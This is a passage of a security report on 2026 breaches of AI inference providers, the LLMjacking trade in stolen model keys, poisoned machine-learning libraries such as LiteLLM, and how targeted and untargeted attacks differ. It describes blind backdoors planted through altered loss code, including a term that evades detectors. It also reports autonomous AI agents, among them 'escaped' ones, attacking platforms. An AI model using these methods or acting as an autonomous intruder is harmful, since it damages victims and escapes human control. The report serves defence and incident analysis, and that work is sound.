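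The altered extension collected details about the user's computer and tried to set up remote access for the attacker. According to Cursor's *Security notice* of 29 October, it added the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in, tried to switch on the computer's remote-login service and tried to connect to the attacker's server. On most Macs and Windows machines, the extension lacked the administrator rights needed to switch on the service, and the malicious code also contained errors, so the attacker could not have logged in. The attacker's key and background programs remained after the extension was removed, so affected users had to do more than uninstall it. Cursor had the hosting company shut down the attacker's server.

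Microsoft analysed the code independently and reached similar conclusions, according to Radar Digital's *Cursor reveals origin of the attack on the Claude Code extension* (2026). At most 5,000 users requested the altered versions, and the attacker could probably control far fewer computers than that.

Like Fireworks, Cursor later reported a larger compromise than it had at first. In its October notice, it named one altered version of the extension and said there was no evidence of others, but in its November update it listed two. Cursor last saw activity by the attacker on 1 November and blocked it. It found no sign that the attacker had reached its production systems, its app updates, customers' code repositories or live queries. It has stopped using Fireworks for inference.

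### Notion's chat transcripts

Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, used Fireworks to run open models inside its product and to sort chats into categories for Insights, a feature that shows customers how they use Notion's AI. According to Notion (2026), Fireworks first reported a problem on the evening of 2 November, nine days after the second entry. Notion examined the data Fireworks had identified and found only artificial test data. It disconnected from Fireworks by the next morning and deleted everything it had stored there on 4 November.

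On 6 November, Fireworks told Notion that the attackers might also have reached customer data. Fireworks confirmed the full dataset on 8 November, and Notion found that it included transcripts of chats between its users and Notion AI. Notion contacted the affected customers the following day. The break-in affected fewer than 1% of workspaces, the shared areas where customers work. For the vast majority of these workspaces, the transcripts had no label identifying their author or workspace. A chat can still identify its author if it mentions a name or a project. Notion advised customers to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into a chat.

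Notion's users had typed the chats in these transcripts as prompts to an AI, and Notion had then sent them to Fireworks to be sorted. Fireworks presumably stored them as a dataset, which its promise not to keep live queries would not cover. A customer that asks a provider whether it retains prompts should therefore also ask whether it retains files uploaded for batch jobs, evaluation and training.

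### Whether one intrusion explains all three

Uber, Cursor and Notion each trace their losses to Fireworks, but David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three. The dates are consistent with at least two intrusions. The attacker read Uber's data on 7 October, so the entry of 24 October cannot have caused that theft. The theft of Notion's transcripts fits the second entry better, because Fireworks reported stolen datasets only after that entry, but an intruder could have copied the transcripts earlier. Cursor has not said publicly when the attacker took its key.

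Fireworks attributes the attacks to a financially motivated group that sells stolen access to language models. Bot Mutiny could not check this and treats it as Fireworks' own claim. The group's supposed business explains an interest in customers' API keys much better than an interest in driver's licences. The altered extension could have served the same business, since it collected the names of environment variables, which might show which developers' machines hold keys for AI models. The group may also have passed some credentials on to other criminals. Nobody has published evidence that would decide between these explanations.

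### The other platforms

*"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026), published through Wiz on 30 October, listed nine companies, starting with Fireworks. Read and McCarthy had added three more by 3 November. Some of the twelve are intermediaries in this report's sense. Others, such as Railway, mainly host ordinary applications, but they store the language model keys that those applications often need. An attacker can therefore get model access from a company that runs no models.

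| Platform | Date in the list | Cause given by the company | How firm the explanation was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | 6 October | Misuse of internal credentials | Stated as fact, but without the original source of the credentials |
| Zeabur | 14 October | Access to credentials | Stated as fact, with a full write-up |
| Lightning AI | 15 October | Access to credentials | Stated as fact |
| OpenCode | 16–17 October | A "legacy system" | Stated as fact, but identifies a place and no method |
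| Railway | 20 October | An intruder gained higher privileges in the systems that build customers' software | Suspected, in a preliminary report |
| Warp | 23 October | Dependence on an outside vendor | Suspected |
| Andromeda, CommandCode, Northflank | 9, 28 and 30 October | None in the list | Open |
| Brev, Trigger.dev, Chainstack | 4–20 October, 1 November, 29–31 October | None; no technical details released | Open |

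Even the firmest of these explanations come from the companies themselves, and "access to credentials" describes only a middle step in an attack. Someone must first have stolen the credentials or tricked an employee into revealing them. Read and McCarthy note that Lightning AI's PyTorch Lightning package had been compromised earlier, which could in principle have exposed credentials, but they do not connect the two events.

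They also found no vulnerability or piece of software common to all the attacks. But in every public report they saw, the attackers were searching for stored environment variables, especially those that gave access to AI models. This shared target is good evidence of a shared motive, but much weaker evidence that a single group was responsible. One group could have carried out all the attacks, and Andromeda called its own incident part of an "industry-wide attack". But several groups could equally have gone after the same kind of key because it had become easy to sell.

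In May 2026, five months before these break-ins, Braintrust, a company that helps developers monitor their AI applications, discovered a similar intrusion into one of its Amazon cloud accounts. The account held keys that customers used to connect to AI models, and Braintrust told them to replace the keys (Paganini, 2026, *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks*).

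The consequences of the October attacks varied widely. Zeabur announced that it would close because of its incident, so its customers lost their hosting as well as their secrets. Posts on social media described the theft of about $371,000 in cryptocurrency using keys stored at Railway. Users of OpenCode, a coding agent, reported bills of hundreds to thousands of dollars after someone else used their AI accounts. Read and McCarthy call these reports anecdotal, and their own evidence about what happened to stolen keys is much better.

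### How thieves turn a key into money

LLMjacking is the use of stolen credentials to access language models or resell that access. The provider of a commercial model bills the key's owner for every use, including use by thieves and their customers. Thieves can therefore sell access at a discount and still keep almost all of the revenue as profit.

Read and McCarthy traced two stolen keys belonging to large organisations. Both keys worked on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for selling access to many companies' models. Read and McCarthy connected them to the breach of one of the platforms attacked in October, which they do not name, because both keys had been in heavy use from that platform's machines before the theft. The timing supports the connection, since the first unauthorised request came within 30 minutes of the theft that the platform reported.

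That first request was a test. Someone using a home internet address tried stolen keys from several organisations within a minute, sending one request with each. The request was for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which failed, and then for Claude Opus 5.5, which worked. For the next few days, each key received only 14 to 120 unauthorised requests a day. Requests on the two keys arrived about a minute apart, which suggests a single program was checking that both still worked. The owners would have had trouble noticing so few extra requests on keys that were normally busy.

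In one of the two cases, after four days, the thieves sent one request to each of a long list of models, including models from Amazon, DeepSeek and OpenAI, to see which ones the key gave access to. All of them worked except Fable. A few hours later, a script looked up the account's usage limits, and the bulk traffic began 22 seconds after that. Over the next thirty hours, the thieves made about 800,000 requests, an average of more than seven a second, before the organisation or its provider dealt with the key. About 90% of the requests succeeded.

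Usage limits might have slowed the thieves, but the key let them spread requests across Amazon's data centres around the world. Amazon rejected only about 6% of the requests for exceeding a limit. The key's owner had presumably permitted the use of multiple regions so that its own software would keep running when one was busy.

Read and McCarthy give the volume of the theft, but the best figures on costs come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published with Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Greig reports that Mandiant had handled cases in which fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day, and that some organisations had lost $1 million in total before they shut the thieves out. Victims included banks, retailers, and technology and transport companies in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region. Organisations usually call in a firm like Mandiant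 when something has gone badly wrong, so these figures show how expensive LLMjacking can become but are a poor guide to the average case.

Google compares LLMjacking with cryptojacking, in which thieves mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. Mining runs up costs gradually, while a language model account can produce a huge bill within hours. Google also found that some groups have begun to break in and collect credentials, then hand the access to others who resell it. This would explain the quiet days in the traced case if the thieves were keeping the keys working until they had a buyer, though they may simply have been busy with other keys.

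杨 reports that the group behind the Fireworks attack aimed to sell access through underground gateways. Liu and colleagues had studied similar routers and shown, by deliberately leaking an OpenAI key, how readily strangers will use one. Customers of such a router may not know that its cheap access is stolen. Their prompts pass through a service run by criminals, which will stop working when the rightful owner cancels the key.

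### Agent swarms and distillation

Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp all posted on X that they had seen signs of an attack by an "agent swarm", meaning many AI agents working at once. Detailed technical accounts of most of the attacks were still lacking at the time. Read and McCarthy describe the whole series as "agentic", but their evidence is the companies' own reports and a general resemblance to other recent attacks by AI agents.

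The speed of the LLMjacking doesn't help answer this question. A simple script can test a batch of stolen keys in a minute or send seven requests a second, and Read and McCarthy identified ordinary scripts and a small client program behind the traffic. Logs from the break-ins themselves would be better evidence if they showed many parallel sessions that changed their approach sensibly when something failed. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp may well have such logs, but outsiders can't check the companies' claims until they publish them.

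The claim is plausible, since OpenAI's escaped agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes that attack as the work of an autonomous system from start to finish. Agents with this ability would make it easier to attack many platforms in one month, but the July case does not show who or what carried out the October attacks.

OpenCode and CommandCode claimed instead that the attackers wanted access for distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation can take an enormous number of answers. Stolen keys would provide these answers free of charge and hide the buyer's identity from the company that owns the stronger model. Read and McCarthy accept distillation as one source of demand for stolen access and note that American AI companies have mainly accused Chinese laboratories of it.

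The traced traffic is consistent with distillation. About three quarters of the successful requests went to Anthropic's Opus models, and anyone copying a model would want a strong one. But a programmer looking for a cheap coding assistant would also want a strong model, and either kind of buyer could produce hundreds of thousands of requests. Fireworks' explanation, that the thieves simply wanted to sell access, is also compatible with distillation, because a reseller doesn't need to know what its buyers do with the answers.

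## Attacks on shared machine-learning libraries

In October 2026, thieves took credentials that customers had stored with intermediaries. Attackers can also steal the same kinds of credentials from customers' own machines by hiding code in a shared library. A criminal group called TeamPCP did this in March 2026 with LiteLLM, a package that forwards queries to language models.

### From source code to an installed program

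The developers of a shared library usually keep its source code in a repository, a store that records every change, often on the website GitHub. To release a new version, they use a build system, which automatically tests the code, packs it into files other people can install, and uploads those files to a registry, a public catalogue of packages. Most machine-learning software uses the programming language Python, whose main registry is the Python Package Index (PyPI). Uploading a new version requires a publishing credential, and anyone who steals one can upload under the developers' name.

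An installer such as pip downloads a package along with its dependencies, which are the other packages it needs, and any dependencies those have. Each package states which versions of its dependencies it accepts, and the installer normally picks the newest of these. Suppose Tarnside's engineers install a toolkit for building AI agents, and the toolkit depends on LiteLLM. If Tarnside's build system reinstalls everything from scratch each morning, a LiteLLM version released early that morning could be running there by nine, even though nobody at Tarnside chose to use LiteLLM.

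FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended directly on LiteLLM. Of these, 88% would have accepted the malicious versions. The count excludes packages that depended on LiteLLM only through another package, so the total number of dependent packages was higher.

An attacker can compromise a shared machine-learning library by slipping a change into its source code, taking over its build system, or stealing a publishing credential and uploading files that bypass both. In the last case, the public source code stays clean, so reading it won't reveal the attack. Attackers can also publish their own package under a name that people or installers will confuse with a real one.

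According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), most malware on the registry arrives as new packages. Malware hidden in an established package is more dangerous because the package already has users whose machines fetch updates automatically. If it finds publishing credentials on a developer's machine, the attackers can use them to poison that developer's packages too.

### How a security scanner exposed LiteLLM

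LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) traces the compromise to late February 2026, when an autonomous AI agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a badly configured build workflow in Trivy's repository and stole a powerful access token. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, and the intruder may have seen some of the new ones. TeamPCP used the access that remained, although it had not stolen the original token.

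On 19 March, TeamPCP changed 76 of the 77 version labels on the component that runs Trivy inside GitHub's build service. Projects that kept requesting one of those versions then received TeamPCP's code. Four minutes later, the group published a malicious version of Trivy itself.

LiteLLM's build system did not specify a version of the scanner Trivy, so it installed a malicious one. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) identifies two other causes: all the build steps shared one environment, and the environment variables included long-lived credentials for publishing releases. The malicious scanner could therefore read those credentials, which a scanner does not need.

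Accounts differ on how the malicious LiteLLM versions were published. CloudSEK, a company that gathers intelligence on cybercriminals, wrote that the poisoned build produced and published them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) cites initial evidence that the attacker bypassed the build system and uploaded the files directly to PyPI. CloudSEK later told The Hacker News that these were two stages of one attack. That doesn't quite resolve the conflict, because leaking a credential from the build is different from publishing the malicious versions through it.

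The evidence favours LiteLLM's account. The official Python advisory, reproduced in full in Schaumann's *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (2026), describes a credential exposed through Trivy and then two uploads. FutureSearch found no release in LiteLLM's repository that matched either version.

### Two malicious versions

The first malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.82.7, appeared on PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. TeamPCP had hidden its code in the part of LiteLLM that acts as a router, and FutureSearch found that the code ran only when a program loaded that part. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. It also contained a file of a type that Python reads every time it starts, so any Python program on the machine would trigger the malicious code, even one that didn't use LiteLLM.

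The code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, the keys developers use to log in to servers, and their command histories. It read environment variables, including those that usually hold keys for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It also requested tokens from the cloud's metadata service, as researchers' code had done on Vertex AI. It encrypted what it found so that only the attackers could read it, and sent it to an internet address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

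If the code ran on a cluster managed by Kubernetes, a common system for running containers, it also tried to read all the cluster's stored secrets and take control of every machine. It tried to install a separate program that would keep contacting the attackers for instructions, even after LiteLLM was uninstalled.

A programming mistake led to the attack's discovery. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that one of the company's engineers received version 1.82.8 through an add-on for the code editor Cursor that depended on LiteLLM. The malicious file started a second Python program, which read the file again and started a third, and so on. According to FutureSearch, the laptop was running about 11,000 processes when the engineer forced it to restart at 11:09, 17 minutes after the version's release. The restart also happened to interrupt the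 installation of the attackers' permanent program. The engineer used the AI coding agent Claude Code to help find the cause, and FutureSearch alerted PyPI and LiteLLM's developers.

Hundreds of automated accounts then flooded the public discussion of the problem on GitHub, and someone using the LiteLLM owner's account closed the discussion. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers very likely controlled that account as well. PyPI quarantined the package, which stopped further downloads, and by 16:00 UTC PyPI and LiteLLM had deleted both versions. LiteLLM hired Mandiant to investigate and released a clean version, 1.83.0, on 30 March.

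LiteLLM reported that the attack had not affected customers of LiteLLM Cloud, its hosted router. Users of its official container image were also unaffected, because the image used fixed versions of its dependencies. In this case, customers who let an intermediary run the software were safer than many who installed it themselves.

### How long and how many

Sources disagree on how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM reported about 40 minutes, FutureSearch reported 46 minutes, and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reported about three hours. PyPI's figure is 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload.

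PyPI's figure is the most credible because PyPI imposed the quarantine. Either of the shorter figures would also mean that PyPI blocked the package more than half an hour before anyone complained about it. A company that checked its logs for only the first 40 minutes could therefore have missed an infection. LiteLLM's advice to treat any installation before 16:00 UTC as suspect covers the whole period.

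The figures for the scale of the attack are harder to compare because they count different things.

| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 46,996 | FutureSearch | Downloads of the two versions in the first 46 minutes |
| Over 119,000 | PyPI | Downloads of the two versions before the quarantine |
| About 434,000 | CloudSEK | Files that the attackers captured during the wider campaign |
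| Over 2,500 | CloudSEK | Organisations that CloudSEK matched to those files |
| 2,188 | SOCRadar | Organisations in the records SOCRadar analysed |

Download counts can overstate the number of infected organisations. *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*, in the Python Packaging User Guide, describes PyPI's public logs, which contain an entry for each download, and a busy build system may fetch the same package many times a day. FutureSearch counted 23,142 downloads of version 1.82.8 by pip and treated each as a separate environment in which the malware had run. That is probably close for automated builds, which usually start Python again soon after installing a package. But many of those environments could have belonged to the same company, and some may have held nothing worth stealing. Downloads of version 1.82.7 are even weaker evidence of infection, because many users would never have loaded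 the router.

CloudSEK based its figure of 2,500 organisations on files that the attackers had taken, which it obtained through confidential sources. It matched each file to an organisation using clues such as the build machine's name and developers' email domains. Its report describes 434,000 exposed "pipelines", or automated build processes, but CloudSEK told The Hacker News that 434,000 was the number of captured files and transfers of stolen data. It also declined to discuss whether it had warned the named organisations or whether any disputed being listed.

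CloudSEK cautions that its figures do not prove that every listed organisation was compromised, though the same report introduces them as "all the impacted victims". Its entry for Volkswagen shows 2,242 build runs and no exposed secrets. Other accounts soon omitted this caution. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary, described the attack as "impacting over 2,500 organizations".

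Most of those organisations did not lose their data through LiteLLM. CloudSEK's dataset covers the whole campaign, including the attacks on Trivy and KICS, a scanner made by the security company Checkmarx. SOCRadar found that 2,085 of the 2,188 organisations it examined (95%) appeared in the data before 24 March. The earliest record dates from 18 minutes after TeamPCP published its malicious version of Trivy.

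The remaining 103 organisations first appeared on the day of the LiteLLM attack. The true number of LiteLLM victims could be larger, because a company already exposed through Trivy could also have installed LiteLLM, and build-system records may miss developers' laptops. It could also be smaller, because some of the 103 may have lost their data through another tool that day.

Few organisations have confirmed a theft or break-in. The Hacker News names three victims of the campaign: Checkmarx, the European Commission and the AI company Mercor. Attackers used credentials stolen through Trivy to enter Checkmarx's repositories. The EU's cybersecurity service concluded with high confidence that attackers had used the Trivy compromise to get into a Commission cloud account and take about 92 gigabytes of compressed data. Only Mercor traced its incident to LiteLLM, and it said that it had contained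 the unauthorised activity.

More victims may emerge, because a copied credential works until its owner cancels it. In July 2026 the FBI warned that criminals were likely to use the stolen credentials long after the original attack. SOCRadar saw a broker on the messaging service Telegram offering more than 150 gigabytes of data from the campaign.

### LiteLLM's second compromise

After March, LiteLLM separated the steps in its build system, replaced long-lived publishing credentials with temporary ones and began signing its container images so that users could check where they came from. Attackers still published another malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October 2026. LiteLLM wrote that this time its own release pipeline had "built, signed and published" it.

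Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the second attack to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM accidentally put the master key for an experimental agent platform in a public repository. The company noticed and removed the file. It also decided to cancel the key, but never did. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The token gave them read and write access to every LiteLLM repository. They then stole similar tokens from two engineers.

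A LiteLLM release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the company's office. That week, to speed up bug fixes, LiteLLM had let any engineer start a release and any other engineer approve it. The attackers pointed the release system at their own code, started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's. Wang notes that the owner's token would have let them switch off the approval rule anyway, though that would have been easier to notice.

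LiteLLM froze the PyPI release after about 1 hour and 43 minutes and removed the container images nearly an hour later. The March attack had not affected users of the official container image, but in October the image also contained the malicious version. The image's signature did not protect users because it showed only that the image came from LiteLLM's release system, which the attackers controlled.

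FutureSearch had argued in March that Trusted Publishers, PyPI's system of temporary publishing credentials, would have prevented the first attack. It probably would have prevented that theft, since Trivy would have had no lasting PyPI credential to copy. But it offers little protection against an attacker who controls the repository and the build system. In LiteLLM's other internal systems, these attackers looked mainly for keys to AI models, which the thieves at Fireworks and the other platforms also wanted that month.

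### PyTorch, Ultralytics and Lightning

Attackers can also poison a library without stealing a credential. In December 2022, the daily test version of PyTorch, the most widely used library for building neural networks, depended on a package called torchtriton that PyTorch kept on its own registry. Someone uploaded another package with that name to the public registry PyPI. Installers that checked both registries chose the PyPI package, which collected system details, login keys and other files from users' home folders. The attack affected people who installed the Linux test version with pip between 25 and 30 December, but not users of the ordinary release. PyTorch's developers renamed the dependency and reserved the old name on PyPI.

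In December 2024, attackers made the real build system of Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition library, produce malicious versions of the library. Others attacked LiteLLM in roughly the same way in October 2026. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook attributes the Ultralytics attack to script injection, in which a build system runs text supplied by an outsider as a command. The attackers had put commands in the name of a proposed change. The malicious versions mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. After the developers removed them, the attackers uploaded two more using an old publishing credential that the project had not cancelled. Aqua and LiteLLM later also left old credentials working.

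PyTorch Lightning, a library that simplifies the training of neural networks, was compromised by malware that spreads from package to package. According to Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published*, versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, both released on 30 April 2026, stole developers' credentials and published infected versions of other packages. Such an attack can keep spreading after the registry removes the first package. Sonatype blamed the takeover of a publisher's account, while the developers' own advisory, OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), described the cause as still under investigation. Lightning AI, the company behind the library, was also among the platforms breached that October.

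### Library code that corrupts the model

All these attacks used a machine-learning library to reach the computer it ran on. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) showed in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* how attackers can also use a library to corrupt the models people train with it.

One attack changes the code that calculates the loss, the measure of a model's errors that training tries to reduce. Many developers take this code from a shared library and have little reason to read it.

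The altered code first calculates the ordinary loss on a batch of training examples. It then makes a temporary copy of the batch, adds a trigger to each example, replaces the correct labels with the attacker's, and calculates a second loss on the copies. It returns a weighted sum of the two:

loss = *α*₀ · loss(ordinary examples) + *α*₁ · loss(examples with the trigger)

The training program receives a single loss value and reduces it as usual, so the model learns the backdoor along with its intended task. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the attack blind because the attacker writes the code in advance and never sees the data, the training or the finished model. Gu and colleagues planted backdoors by adding altered images to the training set, where a careful customer might find them. In the blind attack, the altered examples exist only briefly in memory, so the stored training set stays clean.

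Choosing the two weights is difficult for an attacker who can't watch the training. If *α*₁ is too large, the model becomes noticeably worse at its main task, and if it is too small, the model never learns the backdoor. The code therefore recalculates the weights during training, using multi-objective optimization to look for a change to the model that improves both the main task and the backdoor. The extra calculations slow training, which someone might notice. To limit the slowdown, the code can wait until the ordinary loss is low and add the backdoor near the end.

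In tests on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs, altering a single pixel made a network give the attacker's chosen label about 99% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by a fraction of a percentage point. Another network was trained to count the people in a photograph, but when the trigger was present, it instead identified who was in the picture, with 62% accuracy. Tarnside could train an apparently harmless model with a compromised library and end up with one that could identify its claimants.

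A third backdoor was triggered by a name that film reviewers would mention anyway, so the attacker did not have to alter the input. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a language model to judge whether reviews were positive or negative, and their code taught it to treat those naming the director Ed Wood as positive. It did so 98% of the time. A company could use such a backdoor to make its reputation look better in other firms' analysis of customer opinion.

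Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also added a third term to the loss that trained the model to evade the backdoor detectors of the time. As a defense, they proposed checking the training process instead, by comparing the sequence of calculations behind the loss with a record from a trusted version of the code, which would reveal the extra pass through the model. This works only if the user has a trusted version and repeats the check when the code changes.

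No blind backdoor attack is publicly known outside research. The malware in LiteLLM, PyTorch's test version and PyTorch Lightning stole files or credentials, and the Ultralytics malware mined cryptocurrency. Thieves have reason to prefer these methods because a stolen key can earn money the same day, while someone who plants a blind backdoor must wait for a victim to train and deploy a model, then find a way to send it inputs.

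The lack of known cases is weaker evidence that no attacks have occurred here than it would be for credential theft, because a blind backdoor doesn't need to send anything over the internet or steal an account, which victims might notice. However, the malicious code would still be in the published package, which anyone could compare with the project's source code. After the March attack, LiteLLM compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with their source code and found that all of them matched. This check would miss a backdoor that an attacker had added to the source code itself.

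## How targeted and untargeted attacks differ

The malware in LiteLLM ran on any machine that installed it, whereas the intruder at Fireworks broke into one company's systems. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) had earlier drawn a similar contrast for backdoors, listing six places where an attacker can plant one: library code, outsourced training, pretrained models, collected data, training shared between several parties, and models already in use. Someone who poisons library code sees neither the victim's training data nor the design of its model. This attack therefore assumes the least access of the six, yet it could affect the most victims. A malicious training provider controls the whole training process, but only for its own customers.

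It is tempting to extend this contrast to break-ins in general. The usual argument has four premises:

1. Attackers choose an intermediary deliberately, whereas hostile library code takes whoever installs it.
2. An attack on an intermediary needs more access.
3. It reaches fewer victims.
4. It goes deeper into each victim's data and systems.

Gao and colleagues' ranking does not support the claim about access, because their malicious provider already runs the training and doesn't have to break into anything. They also measure access by how much of the victim's training the attacker can see, which leaves out the work of getting code into the library. TeamPCP didn't need access to LiteLLM's users, but it did need LiteLLM's publishing credential, which it got by first compromising a security scanner, though some intermediaries are much easier to break into.

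The number of victims depends on how widely a service or package is used. The key that researchers found in Azure Cosmos DB could have given access to every customer's database, while many packages have only a handful of users. The harm to each victim varies just as much. An attack on a provider can expose only what customers have given it or let it reach, but library code runs inside the customer's own systems. If Tarnside, the invented insurer, sends a router only draft replies, a poisoned package on its payment server would do far more harm than a break-in at the router.

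The claim that attackers deliberately choose intermediaries mixes the question of whom the attacker chooses with that of what the attacker breaks into. The answers can combine in four ways.

| | The attacker breaks into a running service | The attacker puts hostile code into software that others install |
|---|---|---|
| **Victim chosen beforehand** | One provider, attacked to reach its customers | A package whose hostile code works only inside one company's product |
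| **Whoever is exposed** | Servers found by scanning the internet | The LiteLLM package in March 2026 |

The usual comparison is between a chosen provider and a package that infects anyone who installs it. The two cases differ in both the route of attack and whether the attack is targeted, so comparing them cannot show which difference makes an attack deeper, wider or harder to notice.

### Scanning for exposed servers

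A company that runs LiteLLM as its own gateway does not need an outside router, but its gateway holds the same kinds of keys as a commercial router. Attackers find such servers by scanning internet addresses in bulk.

*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) examined roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways that were open to the internet. An attacker could exploit the weaknesses it describes without knowing who owned the server. Almost one in ten gateways accepted a default administrator key or required no key. Hundreds also had a flaw, CVE-2026-59822, that let a made-up token open a session with the part of the gateway that connects AI agents to outside tools. Another flaw let a logged-in user run code with full rights on the machine, which an attacker could use to steal cloud credentials.

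MLflow, a free platform for managing machine-learning projects, had a flaw that attackers exploited in bulk in August 2026. By default, its server did not require a login for one interface. Attackers used it to make the server send requests to addresses inside the owner's cloud and pass back the replies. One of those addresses was the metadata service, which returned cloud credentials. OSV's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026) dates publication of the flaw to 17 August and lists version 3.15.0 as the fix. Attacks began within hours of the flaw receiving its catalogue number, according to SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*. The attackers therefore had little time to study individual victims.

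However, an attacker could have prepared a list of servers in advance. *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems* describes 80,000 requests that probed for exposed language models, which one researcher took as a sign that somebody was "building target lists". If so, an untargeted scan can lead to a targeted attack.

An attacker can also break in first and then decide whether the target is worth exploiting. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attacks on decoy servers that its researchers set up to look like real AI systems. Some attackers who got into a LiteLLM decoy first asked the model behind it to name itself. Wiz thinks the answer helped them decide whether to steal the key, run up a bill on it or move on. In the same sessions, they read the administrator key from the running program's memory, which takes detailed knowledge of how LiteLLM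 works. But an attacker needs to learn this only once to use the same tool on every LiteLLM server.

Attacks that appear untargeted can still do serious damage. Microsoft (2026) investigated a compromised LiteLLM gateway where the intruders copied the keys and database password from the program's settings. They used the password to copy the gateway's database, which could hold both the model providers' keys and the keys the gateway had issued to its own users. They also installed a program to mine cryptocurrency and removed miners that other attackers had installed. Removing the other miners suggests that they wanted any machine with spare processing power, but they still took the credentials for the victim's AI services.

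On a server running RAGFlow, which lets language models search a company's documents, intruders altered the software so that any new provider key entered there would also be sent to them. Microsoft saw no mining there. The intruders were willing to wait for better credentials, which looks more like what people expect of a targeted attacker. Microsoft judged that the intruders had probably entered both servers through components exposed to the internet.

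Other intruders seem to have overlooked the most valuable resource on the server they compromised. KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* describes a server named "LiteLLM-Proxy", where the security company Darktrace detected cryptocurrency mining on 12 June 2026. The server had access to Amazon Bedrock, and reselling that access would probably have earned more than mining.

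### Library code meant for one victim

Malicious library code can spread widely but have only one intended victim. In 2018, a volunteer who had taken over event-stream, a JavaScript package with more than a million downloads a week, added a dependency containing encrypted code. The code could decrypt itself only inside Copay, a Bitcoin wallet, because it used Copay's product description as the key. It tried to steal from Copay users with large balances but did nothing in other software, and more than two months passed before developers raised the alarm. By contrast, in March 2026, a laptop crash led to the discovery of the second malicious LiteLLM version within minutes.

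Attackers can also infect many machines and choose among them later. In 2023, attackers altered the desktop telephone program of 3CX, which has hundreds of thousands of business customers. The altered program collected information from the computers it reached. The security company Kaspersky found a second, more capable program on fewer than ten machines and concluded that the attackers were particularly interested in cryptocurrency companies. The 3CX program is an application rather than a library, but the attackers relied on the same trust in a supplier's updates.

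These cases show that download counts are a poor measure of harm. Event-stream's malicious code was harmless to almost everyone who installed it, but a few Copay users could have lost their savings.

A library attack on one company can also require a lot of access. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes an attacker who had broken into a software provider and taken over a developer's session with an AI coding assistant. The assistant recommended a package that the attacker had poisoned. After the developer accepted it, the attacker stole the developer's GitHub credentials and released a self-copying program into about 100 of the company's internal code repositories. The attacker then poisoned one of the company's own packages, which infected a second employee. The attacker was inside the company before the poisoned packages took effect, so Gao and colleagues' point about library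 code needing the least access does not apply here.

### A provider attacked to reach its customers

ConnectWise sells software for managing other organisations' computers. Customers had given its cloud backup application access to their Microsoft 365 accounts. In October 2026, attackers gained control of several of ConnectWise's application identities, the accounts such programs use to sign in to customers' systems. ConnectWise is not a machine-learning company, but a break-in at an AI intermediary could spread in the same way. In *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), Microsoft attributes the attack to a group it calls Storm-0940 and considers aligned with the Chinese state.

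The group used the stolen identities to reach more than 2,250 customers' Microsoft 365 environments, making 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, according to IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026). At that rate, it could have tried each environment once in under a minute. "Reached" may only mean an attempted sign-in, so the number of customers who lost data could be much smaller.

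The attackers evidently chose ConnectWise, but they are very unlikely to have chosen 2,250 customers individually, so for those customers the attack was largely untargeted. The same may be true of Fireworks, where the intruder took keys and data from whichever customers had left them accessible. A company that thinks it is too unimportant to be targeted can still lose its data because its provider was an attractive target.

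The Vertex AI upload hijack doesn't fit neatly into the table. The attacker would not have altered Google's library or broken into Google's servers, and could have used the flaw for either a targeted or an untargeted attack.

The clearer cases differ as follows.

| | Chosen provider | Exposed servers | Library code for one victim | Library code for anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Access needed** | A credential or flaw at that provider | Sometimes only a default key | Control of a package the victim uses | Control of any popular package |
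| **Knowledge needed** | How the provider's systems connect to its customers | Flaws in common software | Which packages the victim installs and how to recognise its product | Where people usually keep credentials |
| **Reach** | The provider's customers, possibly thousands | Possibly hundreds of servers | One company, though thousands may install the code | Tens of thousands of installations |
| **Depth** | Whatever customers stored with the provider or let it open | The server's keys and database, sometimes its cloud account | Whatever the chosen product handles | Whatever is on each machine |
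| **Detection** | Mostly by the provider, from its own logs | By each server's owner | Difficult, because most users have no symptoms | Easier, because many people can notice and compare |
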